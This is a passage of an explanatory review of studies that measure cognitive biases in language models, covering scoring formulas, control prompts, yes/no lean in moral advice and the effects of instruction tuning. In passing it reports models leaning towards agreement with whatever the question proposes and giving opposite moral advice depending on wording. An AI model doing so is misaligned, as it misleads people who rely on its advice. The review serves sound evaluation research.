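| GPT-3 curie (smaller) | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (larger) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

The smallest models seldom made the human mistake because they could barely parse the question. GPT-1 answered one problem with "a lot". Most of curie's correct answers were also accidental, since it tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the prompt, which is the solution to one type of problem. A model has to parse much of the question before it can make the human mistake, so the rise in human-like errors from curie to davinci-003 came with an improvement in ability.

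ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, which might explain why the errors vanished. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to give the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems, down from 95%, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as it had with reasoning. Telling davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting errors from 80% to 29%, but it still solved only 28% of the problems because it made more errors of other kinds.

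Solved examples helped davinci-003 far more. After seeing seven, it went from 12% to 92% correct on problems about something that doubles every day. The answer is always one day less than the total, so the model could have learned to subtract one without understanding exponential growth. ChatGPT's developers might have trained it on similar puzzles, though Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) consider this unlikely in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier version of the study.

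Their second test is harder to solve with a trick. It has 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. The davinci-003 model accepted the false assumption in 72% of them, although it gave the relevant fact correctly every time they asked for it directly. ChatGPT accepted it in 16% and GPT-4 in 8%.

Hagendorff and Fabi also reworded the CRT problems. When they removed the phrase "more than", davinci-003 solved every problem of the potato-and-camera type. These versions require only subtraction. If the potato costs $1 and the two items cost $1.40 together, the camera costs $0.40. The model had probably been subtracting in the original problems too, where doing so gives the wrong answer.

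Each CRT problem is also designed to have one very tempting wrong answer, which makes human-like errors easy to find. On a different set of tasks, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most wrong answers did not match a known human bias. Human-like errors were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up only 21.7% of responses.

### Building 30,000 pairs

A pair of scenarios can reveal a bias however capable the model is, while a puzzle with a right answer is no longer informative once models solve it. In Malberg and colleagues' budget test, both versions include the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?", but only the treatment version has another question before it: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

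Malberg and colleagues wrote a template with gaps for each of their 30 biases. In the anchoring template, the gaps are for the type of manager, the organisation and the task. GPT-4o, instructed not to mention any numbers, filled them in to suit a scenario. Where a gap appears in both versions, a program copied the same text into each so the two could not differ by accident.

The 200 scenarios also came from GPT-4o, which listed eight kinds of manager for each of 25 industry groups and invented a decision for each manager to make. Malberg and colleagues chose the 30 biases from a list of 188, mostly by how often management publications mention them. With five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, the full set has 30 × 200 × 5 = 30,000 tests. Malberg and colleagues read all the scenarios and a sample of 300 finished tests, and found flaws in three of the tests that could have affected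 the result.

The two versions of a scenario serve different purposes in different tests. In the test for status-quo bias, the model chooses between two options, one of which is the current arrangement, and the second version makes the other option the current arrangement. A model that judges the options on their merits should pick the same one both times. In the test for loss aversion, the second version changes only the order of the options, and a model counts as biased if it chooses a sure gain over a gamble that could end in a loss both times.

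This second baseline is much less reliable. The published rule would allow a choice between a sure 100 and an even chance of winning 250 or losing 100, and that gamble is worth only 75 on average. A model that takes the sure 100 there makes the better choice by any ordinary standard.

### Two scores for the same pair

Malberg and colleagues needed one score for all 30 tests. They measure how far each answer lies from a reference point and compare the two distances:

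score = *k* × (|*a*₁ − *y*₁| − |*a*₂ − *y*₂|) ÷ max(|*a*₁ − *y*₁|, |*a*₂ − *y*₂|)

The control and treatment answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the reference points are *y*₁ and *y*₂, and *k* is +1 or −1 to account for the order of the options. In most tests both reference points are zero, so the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one.

The paper doesn't state the reference point for anchoring. The anchor itself would be a natural choice, because a positive score would then mean a move towards the anchor, whether high or low. The choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose the anchor is 87% and a model picks 80% in the control and 90% in the treatment. These answers are 7 and 3 points from the anchor, which gives a score of 4/7, or 0.57. Using zero as the reference point instead gives 10/90, or 0.11.

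Dividing by the larger distance also makes equal moves count differently. A plain shift score would divide every change in distance by the length of the scale, which is ten steps when there are 11 options:

| Steps from the reference point, control to treatment | Malberg and colleagues' score | Plain shift score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 to 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 1 |

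A one-step move can therefore receive the maximum score or a tenth of it. Proportions make sense for some quantities, since a manager who raises a budget from 10% to 20% has doubled it. But measuring how much money an irrelevant number would move requires the unscaled shift. Under Malberg and colleagues' rule, an average of 0.4 could come from large moves in every item or from tiny moves close to the reference point in some items.

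The rule also magnifies random variation. Two random picks from 11 options are 3.6 steps apart on average, so random answers would have an average plain shift of 0.36, ignoring the sign. With a reference point of zero, Malberg and colleagues' rule raises this average to 0.54, the same figure they report for a simulated player that answers at random. When the signs are kept, the random player's scores average about zero, so signed averages are a better measure of systematic bias.

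### Strong, weak and reversed biases

The 20 models date from 2024 or earlier. All showed some of the biases, and most average scores were in the human direction. The table lists seven of the ten strongest biases.

| Bias | What the test looks for | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Wanting more information despite confidence in a plan | 0.54 | 0.29 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.70 (three models) |
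| Survivorship bias | Drawing conclusions from successes alone | 0.41 | −0.01 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.82 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Anchoring | Moving towards an irrelevant number | 0.39 | −0.05 (WizardLM-2 7B) | 0.67 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Loss aversion | Avoiding a gamble that could end in a loss | 0.33 | 0.00 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.73 (WizardLM-2 8x22B) |
| Hindsight bias | Judging a forecast by the outcome | 0.33 | 0.12 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.53 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
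| Bandwagon effect | Siding with the majority | 0.33 | 0.01 (Mistral Small) | 0.80 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Impatience only when a reward is immediate | 0.24 | 0.00 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.80 (Phi-3.5) |

The framing effect also averaged 0.41. Like status-quo bias, the disposition effect was strongly reversed on average. People tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, but the models preferred to sell the ones that had lost value.

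The averages hide large differences between models. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest score for anchoring but zero for loss aversion, so no single score can describe how biased it is. GPT-4o scored 0.74 for mental accounting, which means treating the same loss differently depending on what the money was for, and zero for confirmation bias. Anchoring seems to depend on the model or the test, since *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found none in GPT-3.

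The strongest result, for information bias, is hard to interpret. In the original experiments, people ordered medical tests that could not change the patient's care. In this version, the control question is how confident the model is about a plan, and the treatment question is whether it needs more information. That information could be useful, so a careful manager can be fairly confident and still want to know more. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would also get a high score.

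Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between bias and a model's size or general ability. They averaged the absolute values of each model's bias scores, and all 20 averages fell between 0.32 and 0.41. Llama 3.2 1B had one of the lowest averages, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. A low average is therefore not enough to recommend a model. Knipper and colleagues later extended this kind of comparison to 45 models.

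### Moral dilemmas and the pull of "no"

A pair can also keep the scenario and reverse the question. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means you would stay and the second means you would leave.

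Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in pairs like this, and that people did not. The first of their four studies compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models and the people all answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought.

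The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they endorsed doing nothing more often. They showed this bias whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so a simple habit of following moral rules can't explain it.

A model that tends to answer "no" could appear to have omission bias, because "no" favours inaction when the question is whether to act. Cheung and colleagues therefore rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions for a second study, with 474 new participants. The models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study found both biases again, using everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

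Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to separate a preference from a lean. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that endorse a course of action when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₂ the share when "no" endorses it:

preference = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

lean = *p*₁ − *p*₂

If a model endorses leaving the meeting 20% of the time in the first wording and 60% in the second, its preference is −0.2, slightly against leaving, and its lean is −0.4, towards "no". Both scales run from −1 to 1. A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that the model was strongly against leaving.

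The two biases differ in how clearly they are errors. Many people hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that favours inaction may be applying that principle consistently, but no moral principle justifies giving opposite advice because a question is worded differently.

Huang measured the lean in ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, with 1.35 million calls in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest lean, −0.91, and answered "no" almost regardless of what "no" meant. Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no" to separate the effect of the word from that of its position, and traced −0.70 of this lean to the word and −0.21 to the position.

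Some of the newest models show a different bias. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a lean of only −0.08, which could be chance. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna showed a preference of 0.42 for the option that agreed with the question, whichever course of action that was. Agreeing with an ordinary yes-or-no question always means saying "yes", so a pull towards agreement and a pull away from the word "yes" could cancel out. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern more weakly. The lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is therefore not a general feature of language models.

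The bias towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the five models tested leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. The researchers had expected them to agree too readily, as people often do in surveys. Changing the English answer options from A and B to "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

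In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the base version and Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, had neither. Chatbot training therefore seems to have introduced the biases, at least in this family of models. Maier told Dolan that the team did not test whether such advice changes what people decide.

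### Preferences and beliefs

Economists often separate biases in preferences from biases in beliefs. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that models' answers differ between the two. They gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each, and sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other. An answer counted as human-like only if it was irrational and matched what most people choose, a stricter rule than Binz and Schulz used for GPT-3.

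One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 instead and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

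The largest recent model from each company gave these results:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models showed less of this split. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions. As models improved, they became more rational about beliefs and less rational about preferences. Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that RLHF pushes models towards human preferences and that more data and computing power help them find statistical truths.

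With only six preference questions, a single question can change the overall result, and asking it 100 times doesn't make it more representative. Bini and colleagues also defined "rational" narrowly, counting only the safe option in both parts. They classified gambling both times as "other", although someone who does this is just as consistent and simply likes risk. They also put both parts in one prompt, where a model could detect that the parts are equivalent, whereas Malberg and colleagues sent the two versions separately.

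To see whether the split extends beyond textbook questions, Bini and colleagues had models forecast a series of numbers from a chart. Each number equals a fraction *ρ* of the previous one plus random noise. If the last number is 40 and *ρ* is 0.2, the best forecast for the next is 8. People tend to overestimate how much of the last value will persist, and might forecast 24, as if *ρ* were 0.6. The smaller models made the same error, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true *ρ*.

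But the larger models also made the human error when forecasting five steps ahead, and their one-step forecasts got worse once they knew the form of the equation. Their beliefs were therefore less reliably rational than the ten belief questions suggested. Telling models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the original questions by only 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs.

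*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found the same kind of split within a single investment task. When the researchers added cues that had no bearing on the payoffs, the models' probability estimates stayed close to Bayes' rule, but their investment recommendations changed with the cues. A bank that checked only the probabilities would have missed the bias in the advice.

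## Checking that a bias score is not produced by the test itself

Knipper and colleagues collected more than 2.8 million replies from 45 models. Averaged over eight biases, the share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. Either figure could partly reflect faults in the questions, or in the program that read the replies, rather than biases in the models.

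The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 question templates, 20 to 40 for each bias. A program filled the gaps in each template in 25 ways, and the researchers gave the models each resulting question at five levels of detail. They classed each reply as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The score is the share of all replies that were biased, so unrelated replies lower it.

Unlike Malberg and colleagues, they describe no control prompts, so a model might have given the "biased" answer even if the prompt had lacked the feature meant to cause it. In one of their examples, people start laughing as you enter a room, and you must say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model answering at random would be scored as biased two-thirds of the time. A very small model's high score may come mostly from guessing. *CogBias* (2026) avoids this problem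 by pairing every test with a version that lacks the feature and using only tasks with a computable correct answer.

### Items with more than one explanation

In another example, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the second as a framing bias, but a model that does so may just have failed to convert 11% mortality into 89% survival.

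A model may prefer a surgeon with an 83% success rate to a better one with 11% mortality. One check is to give both figures as survival rates, 83% and 89%. A model that still picks the worse surgeon has trouble comparing numbers. If it now picks the better one, it may have picked the other at first only because 83 is larger than 11. A riskier operation can separate this from framing. If one surgeon has 60% mortality and the other a 30% success rate, a model swayed by positive wording would pick the second, while a model that picks the larger number would pick the first, who is better.

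In the researchers' regressions, whether a model had reasoning abilities explained about 22% of the variation in framing scores and less than 4% for every other bias. This is consistent with difficulty in arithmetic affecting the framing scores, although reasoning could also help a model avoid being swayed by how a question is worded.

One test offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. To tell ordinary caution from an excessive fear of losses, a researcher could add 50 coins to every outcome, so that the choice is between a sure 150 and a gamble with an 80% chance of 250 and a 20% chance of nothing. The averages are still 50 apart, but no outcome is a loss. A model that is only cautious should take the sure coins both times, while one that gambles only in the second version treats losses specially.

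The same fault can make a sensible preference look like a reversed bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Loss aversion scored −0.586 on a scale from −1 to 1, the largest reversal of the six biases tested. But a model that prefers the gamble in both versions of that test gets a negative score. Kraishan acknowledges that anyone who simply chose the option with the higher average payoff would get one too.

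Low bias scores can be just as hard to interpret. In the example for confirmation bias, you have a fever and a sore throat that are "probably the flu", and the doctor says it might be strep throat but it is too early to tell. Asking for flu medication counts as biased, although the evidence for strep is no better and the sensible course is to wait for a test. Models avoided the biased answer on about 88% of the confirmation prompts. If the other prompts resemble this one, the models may only have deferred to the doctor.

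### Anchors that carry information

Knipper and colleagues illustrate anchoring by stating that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate highways last year, then asking how many people live in the state. The answer is more than 20 million, and a reply in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased. But if so few people really had used the highways, that would be good evidence of a small population.

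Psychologists measure the pull of an anchor with an index:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between the anchors they were given. It is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if their answers move as far as the anchors do. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) takes 0.49 as the typical human value and compares it with results from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model's median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented goods.

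The anchor was the only information about the invented goods, so using it was arguably rational. An even mixture of the two kinds of question would average about 0.48, almost exactly the human value, even though the model did not behave like people on either kind. A better test would include questions the model can partly answer. It should also measure the model's confidence, because *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong and follow one when they are right but unsure.

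Researchers can also make the number obviously irrelevant. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used two kinds of question. The first kind had the usual two steps, such as asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. The second kind only mentioned an unrelated number beforehand, such as saying that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before asking how much a pelican weighs. GPT-4o showed anchoring on 36.7% of the first kind and 12.8% of the second, and seven of the ten other models also had a lower rate on the second kind. The researchers used a different threshold for anchoring with each kind, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that much of the anchoring in the usual design comes from models treating the number as a hint.

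### Labels and misread replies

A model may pick an option because of its letter, regardless of the option's content. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna picked the first of four options in 97% of queries. Numbered labels carry a similar risk if a model tends to pick low numbers.

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses questions with three options, A, B and C, that differ in how biased they are. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. It will appear biased 60% of the time if the most biased option is always A, but only 20% of the time if that option is always C. If the most biased option appears equally often under each letter, the model will pick it 33% of the time, the same rate as random guessing, which should not count as evidence of bias.

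The program that reads the replies can also introduce errors. Knipper and colleagues let models answer freely. Their program finds stretches of text at least 80% similar to one of the options, then weights each match by the positive and negative words near it. If two options were "surgeon A" and "surgeon B", a mention of either would also count as a mention of the other, because they differ in only one character out of nine. The exact match would score higher, but the words around it could reverse the result. The researchers don't report comparing the program's readings with a person's.

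Kraishan asked for a fixed format and accepted only numbers within the range of the options. Even so, one model gave a quantity instead of an option number in 7.2% of its replies, mostly on anchoring questions. If eleven numbered options run from 0% to 100%, "10" could mean 10% or the tenth option, which is 90%. Kraishan left these replies out.

Leaving replies out can also hide a result. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, a task in which people tend to favour their own group. The model refused in 0% to 23.8% of trials, depending on the prompt, so the remaining answers were not comparable samples. At first the program logged these refusals as unreadable, because they contained curly apostrophes and its list of refusal phrases had straight ones.

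### Memorised experiments

Famous experiments appear in training text together with their results, so a model may match the human result by recalling it. The altered puzzles that GPT-3 got wrong were an early test for this. Bose's design goes further by running each experiment both in its textbook form and with invented content, and by naming the experiment in only some prompts.

One of these experiments was Asch's study of conformity, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. About a third of people go along with them. Three open models almost never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task and 39.2% on an invented one, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the wrong one. The two Llama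 models still ignored the group. Testing only with prompts that named the experiment would have measured how gpt-oss-120B plays the part of a subject.

With an added instruction to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of named textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones, which suggests that it was recalling the specific experiment. In gpt-oss-120B, by contrast, the framing effect was stronger on an invented scenario than on the disease problem, though it appeared only when the prompt named the effect. Recall of the published percentages cannot explain this, but the model may have learned how framing experiments are expected to turn out. Using new scenarios alone therefore doesn't rule out learned expectations. The framing result is tentative, since Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

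A model's answers can change after a test is reworded even if the model has not memorised the original. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) found that most models answered inconsistently when an equivalent story set in the skies replaced the classic trolley problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that accuracy on a knowledge test fell when the form of the questions changed, and that web searches missed much of the memorisation it inferred. Sensitivity to wording alone could produce some of these changes.

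A control set can help separate a real bias from an effect of the test. *Seeing Is Locating* reports a test in which GPT-6 Luna and Jev had to pick which of four texts appeared word for word in a public dataset. Both picked the original slightly more often than chance. But they did so at nearly the same rate for 200 unpublished descriptions, so they probably favored the style of unaltered text.

The evidence of memorisation is stronger for standard questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

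### Sensitivity to wording

A model can also give different answers to equivalent questions it has never seen. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of benchmark questions when researchers paraphrased them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites moral judgements that changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

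An average score can hide whether a bias depends on wording. Suppose each of ten items has four wordings. One model gives the biased answer in two wordings of every item, and another gives it in all four wordings of five items. Both score 50%, but only the second model's bias persists when an item is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting separately what a model gets right reliably, on average, and at least sometimes. Researchers could report bias scores the same way.

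Bose describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro that measured eleven biases in eight models. For most biases, the choice of wording added more uncertainty than chance variation between replies, and many of the effects failed a conservative test across wordings. Comparing these two sources of variation requires several replies to each wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with only one reply per wording, ordinary randomness looks like an effect of wording.

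Knipper and colleagues varied the wording across their five levels of detail. More detail usually lowered bias, by up to 14.9 percentage points for availability. The exception was overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances might explain it, which increased with more detail. The paper reports an increase of up to 8.8%, but its averages for each level show resistance to this bias falling from 66.7% to 52.3%. That drop of 14.4 points is almost as large as the improvement for availability.

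Many of the more detailed prompts also told the model to be objective, accurate or fair, so their effect reflects both the extra information and these instructions. For availability bias, two-thirds of the gain came at the second level of detail, before these instructions appeared. Adding the instructions to the shortest prompt would show how much effect they have on their own.

### Why the item is the unit of evidence

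Asking a model the same question many times shows precisely how it answers that question, but says little about how it would answer others. With *J* items and *R* calls per item, the uncertainty of an average score follows from

variance of the average = (variance between items ÷ *J*) + (variance between calls ÷ (*J* × *R*))

More calls on the same items reduce only the error from variation between calls. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between items and also between calls. Ten thousand calls spread evenly over five items give a standard error of 0.134, while one call on each of fifty items gives 0.06. Treating the ten thousand calls as independent would give about 0.004, which is roughly 32 times too small. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication.

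Kraishan made 12,350 calls but used only five items for each bias, and therefore tested significance on the five item averages. With only five averages, a bias score must be at least 2.78 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96. The framing score of −0.336 easily met this threshold, but the loss-aversion score of −0.586 did not meet it because the size of the effect varied too much between items. All seven models scored in the same direction on loss aversion, but they all answered the same five items, so their agreement cannot make up for the small number of items.

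Paraphrases and filled-in templates are not fully independent items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of a different subject, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. By that rule, Knipper and colleagues have 220 units, with only 20 each for four of their eight biases. Malberg and colleagues have 200 scenarios but only one template for each bias, so their results may extend to other managers in other industries, but not necessarily to other ways of testing the same bias. Kraishan's five loss-aversion items came from one of these templates and share its flaw.

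Researchers can keep the repeated calls in their analysis. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests whether repeating a statement changes how language models rate it. It uses 100 statements, with ten runs for each repeated one. Its statistical model separately estimates how much ratings vary between statements and between runs of the same statement.

Even a reliable item-level result can depend on the scoring rule. Kraishan found the framing effect reversed in all seven models, whereas Malberg and colleagues found an average of 0.41 in the human direction with the same collection. Kraishan used newer models, fewer items, repeated sampling and a different formula, so he cannot tell which of these differences matters. Applying both formulas to the same answers would at least show whether the formula changed the sign.

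### Whether the tests predict behaviour

A score can be the same on every repetition and still measure the wrong thing, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. A stricter check is whether the score predicts what the model does in a realistic task. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality predicted this behaviour poorly, and recommends behavioural tests close to the tasks models will perform.

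Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared order effects when models searched for evidence and when they were given it in the prompt. Ten models answered questions about invented facts with a search tool that they could use up to three times. The first page of results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the full evidence was in the prompt, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model. For MiniMax M2.5, the effect was 66 points with search and 0.5 without.

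The version without search was also easier, because the models didn't have to decide which documents to open. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but did in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't open it. For this model, order mainly seems to have affected what it read. With the misleading document first, MiniMax chose the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it opened the correct document. A high place in search results also usually signals relevance, so the order may have carried some information.

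Tests of sunk cost, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it, show a similar contrast. Bose found no sign of it in gpt-oss-120B under any of twelve conditions. Xiao and Yu gave nine other models a record of ten failed search steps, and most of them changed strategy less often than after a neutral record of the same length. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 for seven others. Describing the failed work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so this may not be the human bias, which psychologists link to personal responsibility. But the effect still matters in practice, and a written scenario could easily miss it.

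### A checklist for reading a bias score

- Find the control prompt. If there is none, work out what random answers would score.
- Read several items and see whether a careful person could defend the "biased" answer.
- Check whether the options changed places and labels, and whether people checked a sample of the program's readings. Refusals and unreadable replies should have their own figures.
- Count the templates and independent scenarios, then see whether the error bars use that number or the number of calls.
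- Look for several wordings of each item, with repeated calls for each wording.
- If the experiment is famous, look for a version with new content and no mention of its name.
- Before relying on the score for a particular use, look for a test of the same model on a similar task.

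## Finding what strengthens or weakens a bias

Even a reliable bias score doesn't show where the bias came from or how to reduce it. To find out, researchers change one thing, such as the training data, the prompt or the amount of reasoning, and measure the bias again.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can make a bias much stronger, as Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found in *Instructed to Bias* (2023). They tested models for three biases before and after tuning.

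The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure thing. Suppose you choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In a second problem, both chances are four times as large, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone who chooses the $4,000 in the first problem should also choose it in the second, but many people switch to the sure $3,000.

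Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion, but it does not follow from the premises, because the transparent gems might all be emeralds. The control version uses invented words such as "zint" and "thade", which nobody has beliefs about.

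The decoy effect occurs when adding an option that nobody should pick changes how people choose between the others. For example, phone A costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and phone B costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone that costs $440 and has a rating of 50 is worse than B on both price and quality, but better than A on quality. Adding it tends to push people towards B.

The score is the share of treatment prompts on which a model picks the target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it does. For the certainty effect, the target is the $3,000 option. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, so the score measures how much more often the model is right when belief and logic agree.

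| Bias | T5, before → after | Mistral, before → after | GPT-3 → davinci-002 → davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |

The davinci-003 model was also trained with RLHF, so its higher scores might mean that human feedback adds bias of its own. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how these models differ. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are easier to interpret, though the rise in T5's certainty effect could be chance. The decoy effect was less consistent. Tuned T5 scored −0.18 when the decoy favoured the expensive product, but it had picked that product almost every time without a decoy, so its score could hardly have gone up.

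The low scores before tuning are hard to interpret. In the decoy test, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. A model that ignores what the options say cannot show a bias that depends on them, so part of the increase in bias after tuning may come from greater ability. Greater ability also led larger GPT-3 models to make human-like errors on the potato-and-camera problems. Itzhak and colleagues also used a different method for each group, comparing the probabilities that the untuned models gave to each possible answer but taking the tuned models' answers from the text they wrote.

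Untuned Mistral is another reason for doubt. When the prompt included a few examples of the answer format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29. The untuned model seems to have had the bias already, but the test didn't detect it until the prompt showed how to answer. The other untuned models' scores stayed low even with examples.

### Swapping datasets between models

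Comparing a model before and after tuning cannot show whether the instruction data contained the bias or only brought out one the model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated these two explanations by swapping instruction datasets between models.

They started with two open models whose biases had gone in opposite directions after tuning. OLMo-7B, tuned on a set of conversations called Tulu-2, scored −0.13 for the certainty effect. T5-11B, tuned on a large collection of language tasks called Flan, scored 0.17. The models differ in both their original training (pretraining) and their instruction data, so either could explain the gap. The researchers therefore tuned each model on the other's dataset as well:

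| | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | original pairing | swapped |
| T5-11B | swapped | original pairing |

If the instruction data determine the biases, models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases, and if pretraining determines them, models with the same pretraining should. To see how much the scores vary by chance, the researchers trained each combination of pretrained model and instruction data three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the training examples.

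They then measured 32 biases in every model, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' scenarios, and treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates. Tuned models that shared a pretrained model were 1.18 units apart on average, and those that did not were 1.33 apart. Models that shared instruction data were 1.24 apart, and those that did not were 1.28 apart. Sharing a pretrained model made about three times as much difference as sharing instruction data. The original models had gone in opposite directions on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, and most of the swapped models kept the direction of their pretrained model.

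Neither influence was overwhelming. Models with the same pretraining were only 11% closer to each other than to the rest. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a developer who finds a bias in one training run may not find it in the next. Averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

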